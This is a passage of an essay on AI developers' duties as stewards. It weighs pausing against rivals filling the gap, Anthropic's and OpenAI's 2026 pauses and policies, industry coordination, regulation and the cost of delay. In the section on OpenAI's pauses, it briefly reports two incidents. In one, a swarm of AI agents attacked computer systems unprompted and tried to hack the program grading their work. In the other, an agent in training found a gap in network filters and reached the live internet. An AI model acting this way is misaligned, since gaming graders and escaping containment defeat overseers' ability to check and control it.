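That assumes the rivals are equally careful. If their replacement work is c times as dangerous as the steward's, and leakage is L, the risk removed is 1.25 × (1 − cL).

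| What the steward does | How rivals respond | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | They replace nothing | 1.25 |
| Stops | They replace 80%, equally carefully | 0.25 |
| Stops | They replace all of it, equally carefully | 0 |
| Stops | They replace 80%, at 1.5 times the danger | −0.25 |
| Carries on, but halves the danger of its own work | No change | 0.63 |

In Condon's oil example, leakage of about 35 percent wiped out the owner's gain. A steward could tolerate far more because so much is at stake. A quarter of a percentage point is 20 million expected lives, or $20 trillion at the $1 million a life used earlier. Even if stopping destroyed a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing, leakage would have to exceed 98 percent before the financial loss outweighed the lives saved.

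Whether restraint lowers or raises the risk matters much more. At 80 percent leakage, restraint raises the risk once the replacement work is more than 1.25 times as dangerous as the steward's own. Nobody can measure this ratio, c, that precisely. Every developer is tempted to believe that its rivals are more careless, and they can't all be right, so a steward should be suspicious of its own estimate when it favors continuing.

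At 80 percent leakage, a company removes more than twice as much risk by making its work safer, without doing less of it, as it does by stopping, because it leaves rivals no gap to fill. If rivals copied the improvement and also halved the danger of their own work, total risk would fall by 2.5 points. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the hope of such copying a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that other companies adopt published safety methods, and that recruits and customers reward the company that leads. There is some evidence of copying, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first safety policy. But a framework costs a company far less than a delay, so this doesn't show that rivals would copy an expensive restraint.

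The calculation leaves out the safety research that people could do if the whole field slowed down, which counts in favour of restraint. It also assumes that the steward has rivals. A steward that controlled all advanced AI would have no leakage and could remove the whole risk by stopping.

### Promising to stop alone

Anthropic relied on much the same reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the old rule required Anthropic to halt training of a model once its abilities passed a set level, unless the company was sure the model was safe. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

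Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the terms used above, Anthropic expects high leakage and a c above 1, but it estimates neither and acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

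When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. These are reasons why the promise would be hard to keep, but they don't show that keeping it would do no good, which a steward would need to know.

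*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections and that it added regular reports on overall risk. GovAI's first reaction was still rather negative.

The new policy contains narrower promises about delay. They apply once a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or once AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to. Anthropic makes no firm promise for a close race against a careless rival, though it would "strongly consider" pausing. The omission is defensible because stopping is most likely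 to backfire in such a race, but this is also the situation people worry about most.

This reasoning can cause the race it describes. Suppose four developers each contribute 1.25 points of risk, and each correctly believes that the others would replace 80 percent of its work if it stopped. Each finds that stopping alone would remove only 0.25 points, so all four continue, even though stopping together would remove 5 points.

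Anthropic has a partial safeguard against this. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its own risk with the risk from other developers, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. The report must also state what the company did to warn the public and to push for regulation. A steward should adopt a similar rule that requires it to work harder to change its rivals' behaviour if it uses that behaviour as an excuse.

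OpenAI's pauses in 2026 differed in that they responded to faults in its own controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two causes for the August slowdown. The first was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. The second cause was preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

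On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had checked the repair. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

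The ordinary duty of care is enough to explain both pauses. Leakage hardly matters in a pause this short, since rivals can't take over much work in 11 days and the repair lasts. For the same reason, the pauses are poor evidence of whether a developer would give up its lead. By 11 September, 24 days after the August announcement, Astra was on the market. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so strong that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

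### Slowing down together

An agreement among developers can reduce risk much more than one developer's restraint. If developers responsible for three quarters of the risk each halved their share, and outsiders undid a fifth of the gain, total risk would fall by 1.5 points. That is six times the reduction the steward achieves by stopping alone at 80 percent leakage, and no member would have to stop developing AI.

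People in the industry called for something like this in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. Days later Amodei proposed that companies slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave.

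Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other developers supported the call, while policymakers remained divided.

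The evaluators matter to the argument because Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on "strong evidence" of what those competitors do, and companies seldom show rivals their safety work. An evaluator inside each company could supply that evidence without revealing trade secrets.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

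Public statements of support are weak evidence of a secret agreement, but the worry about collusion is reasonable. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Customers may disagree, since a slowdown in which no seller falls behind its rivals resembles the coal companies' joint cut in output. Good intentions would not exempt a steward from competition law. An agreement to test models before release would be legally safer than one to improve them more slowly.

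Eleven days after the subscribers sued, six AI companies joined President Trump in signing an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is less kind, describing the terms as companies pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves. An accord that does not limit the pace of AI development gives rivals no opening to overtake the signatories and customers little to sue over, but it removes only the risk that better internal management can remove.

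OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has yet to define the thresholds or how a developer would pass them. Those details would determine whether the plan slowed any developer down.

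### Rules that bind everyone

If a law halved the danger from every developer, total risk would fall by 2.5 points. If a fifth of the risk came from developers outside the law's reach, and those developers did not expand, it would fall by 2 points. With a law, competitors would also avoid the legal trouble that comes with making an agreement among themselves. Anthropic accepts in its policy that outside bodies should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

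Amodei outlined such a law in November. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the government control the pace of the most advanced work. It would also set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter series *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself.

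Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he thinks both a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are possible.

Politics may defeat all of these plans. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, although Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Amodei had earlier compared the slowness of lawmakers to that of Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings* (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

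Supporting binding rules is still the easiest part of a steward's duty to justify. Lobbying costs little compared with giving up a model, and a rule also limits rivals, whose response makes the effect of one steward's restraint so uncertain. It would be hard to defend a steward that opposed a sound law because the law would bind it too, however careful its own engineers were.

### The cost of waiting

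Slowing AI down could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a sufficiently capable AI might prevent most of those deaths.

The philosopher's simplest model counts only years of life for people alive today. On average they have 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

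(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Even when a high risk is acceptable, waiting may be better because it could lower the risk. When Bostrom allows for safety research, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when research makes slow but real progress, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves little if progress is very slow. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A steward could follow that plan and still impose a real pause at the most dangerous moment.

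About 170,000 people die each day, so delaying AI by a year would lose at most 62 million lives, or just under 0.8 percent of the world's population. The delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the total risk is 5 percent, a year of extra safety work has to remove about a sixth of it. Amodei believes that a year or two could reduce the danger greatly, which would easily exceed that threshold, but nobody has shown how much a year would achieve.

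Leakage reduces the harm from delay as well as the benefit. Suppose the steward does a quarter of the field's work and stops, and rivals replace 80 percent of that work. The field slows by 5 percent, so a breakthrough two years away arrives about 38 days late. The delay would lead to at most 6.5 million deaths, while removing 0.25 percentage points of risk would save 20 million expected lives. Someone who thinks restraint by one steward is futile because rivals will fill the gap can't also claim that it would deprive the world of cures for long.

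Adding up years of life is also a poor guide to what a steward owes each person. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people would pass this test if the other 3 percent lived for 1,400 years. A trustee with a duty of impartiality could hardly agree to that. Bostrom's model is fairer because everyone faces the same odds, but a body that serves people rather than a total of years needs some further limit on the risks it may take.

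In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom claims less than the 97 percent figure suggests. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the paper leaves out other important factors, including the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake. People also care about more than their own lifespans. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of the paper observe that wanting one's children to have happy lives is a reason to wait, while wanting the same for one's parents is a reason to hurry.

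### Whose estimate and whose consent

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, but a steward of AI would be deciding for 8 billion people who disagree about whether to proceed. Some of them would still disagree even if everyone accepted the same facts. If a successful AI would add 20 years to each life, someone with 60 years left would gain life expectancy by accepting an extinction risk of up to 25 percent, while someone with eight years left would gain by accepting up to 71 percent. A grandmother and her grandson could therefore want opposite things even if both reasoned correctly about their own lifespans.

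People also disagree about the facts, and this can change the decision. The survey of AI researchers that Jones used gave a median extinction risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk, it would fail the 0.8-point test at 5 percent, where it removes 0.5 percentage points, but pass at 10 percent, where it removes a full point.

Lashkari suggests dealing with this through what economists call ambiguity aversion. The decision-maker judges each possible action by whichever plausible probability of disaster makes it turn out worst, then picks the action whose worst case is best. In this example the steward would use the 10 percent figure and wait. The method suits someone who can't undo a mistake, but it lets whoever has the most frightening plausible estimate determine the decision. It also has to be applied to the benefits, because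 if AI might save far more lives than expected, waiting has a terrible worst case too.

The steward still has to decide, because carrying on is also a decision. Disagreement is a reason to publish the estimates it relies on, to hear from people who would bear the risk without sharing much of the profit, and to prefer steps it can reverse. A pause can end after six months if it achieves nothing. It isn't fully reversible, because some people may die of cancer in those months whom faster AI progress might have saved, but humanity would survive the mistake.

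Because unborn beneficiaries can't consent to changes in a trust, England's Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets a judge approve a change on their behalf, generally only if it would benefit them. A steward of AI could apply the same test to future people. Delaying AI by a few years would do very little harm to people born in the next century, whereas extinction would mean that they never lived.

Philosophers have long disputed whether never being born would harm future people, since there would be nobody to suffer the loss. Bostrom leaves them out of his model. If the steward counted just one future generation as large as today's population, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points to be justified. People already alive have enough to lose to justify some caution, however the dispute is resolved.

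### A guardian that keeps the keys

A company could also use the duty to reduce other people's risks as an excuse for power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's company was ahead in the race and preparing to list its shares. Karpf's complaint doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, because a company that believes its own warnings can still benefit from rules that keep its competitors behind it.

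If rivals are so careless that the steward's withdrawal would raise total risk, the leakage formula implies that its expansion might lower it. The steward could then be tempted to conclude that it has a duty to outcompete them. Amodei recognises a version of this tension, in which a company at the front can pull others toward safety more effectively but also speeds up the whole field. If two companies reasoned this way, each would speed up to protect the world from the other.

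The best reply is to limit the means a steward may use. A pension fund that worries about Exxon may vote, argue and lobby, but it may not sabotage an oil rig. The steward's duty should likewise be limited to persuasion, shared safety research, lawful agreements and support for rules that others make. It should not include hacking a rival's computers or taking over its work by force, even if the calculations seem to favour doing so, because they depend on the steward's own view of how careful it is.

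Another test of a steward's motives is whether it would accept the same rule if it were in third place, and would hand over control to a more accountable body if one came along. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project was a commitment of this sort, which makes its absence from the company's new principles more troubling. Even these limits don't make the steward legitimate, but they reduce the damage if its judgment turns out to be bad.

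### Promises nobody can enforce

A critic could say that the steward has a mission statement rather than a duty if no court will hear claims from the people at risk. Anthropic's dropped commitment supports this view. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believe the company broke its word, and that some now consider AI developers' safety commitments worthless. The company's board could make the change after consulting the trust, without needing anyone outside to agree.

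Duties can still affect behaviour without a court to enforce them. Judges won't enforce Britain's constitutional conventions, but governments follow them because breaking one is politically damaging. A declared duty gives employees a reason to object, evaluators a standard to measure against and lawmakers a text to build on. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, so a breach is more likely to become known.

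Governments keep to conventions partly because voters can remove them, but humanity can't vote out a steward. Anthropic's annual outside review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the result was safe. An unenforceable duty can still constrain a steward, but it is weakest when the steward has most to gain by breaking it. A steward that took the duty seriously would try to make it enforceable by giving independent evaluators the right to publish their findings and a public authority the power to stop the steward.

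### The least and the most a steward could owe

The weakest defensible version of the duty is ordinary care. The steward must not expose the people it serves to a serious risk from its own systems unless it has a strong argument, which outsiders can check, that the benefit to those people justifies the risk. It must stop when its controls fail, as OpenAI did in September, and warn people about dangers it discovers, including those that other developers create. This version doesn't depend on an estimate of leakage or on universal-owner theory, and almost any account of what fiduciaries owe would support it.

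The most demanding version that still seems defensible requires the steward to reduce the total risk from AI by every lawful means whose benefit to humanity exceeds its cost. The steward would have to share safety methods with rivals, join any lawful agreement that left people safer, and support binding rules even if those rules made it lose the lead. Before each major training run, it would have to document why continuing was safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that such documentation should be compulsory for frontier reinforcement learning.

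Under this version, the steward would also have to stop alone if that would lower total risk enough to outweigh the lives lost to delay. It could use the danger from more careless rivals as a reason to continue only if it had published evidence about them and an independent body had accepted that evidence. If stopping would put more people in danger, the steward would have no duty to stop, but it would still have to work for an agreement or a law that made stopping safe.
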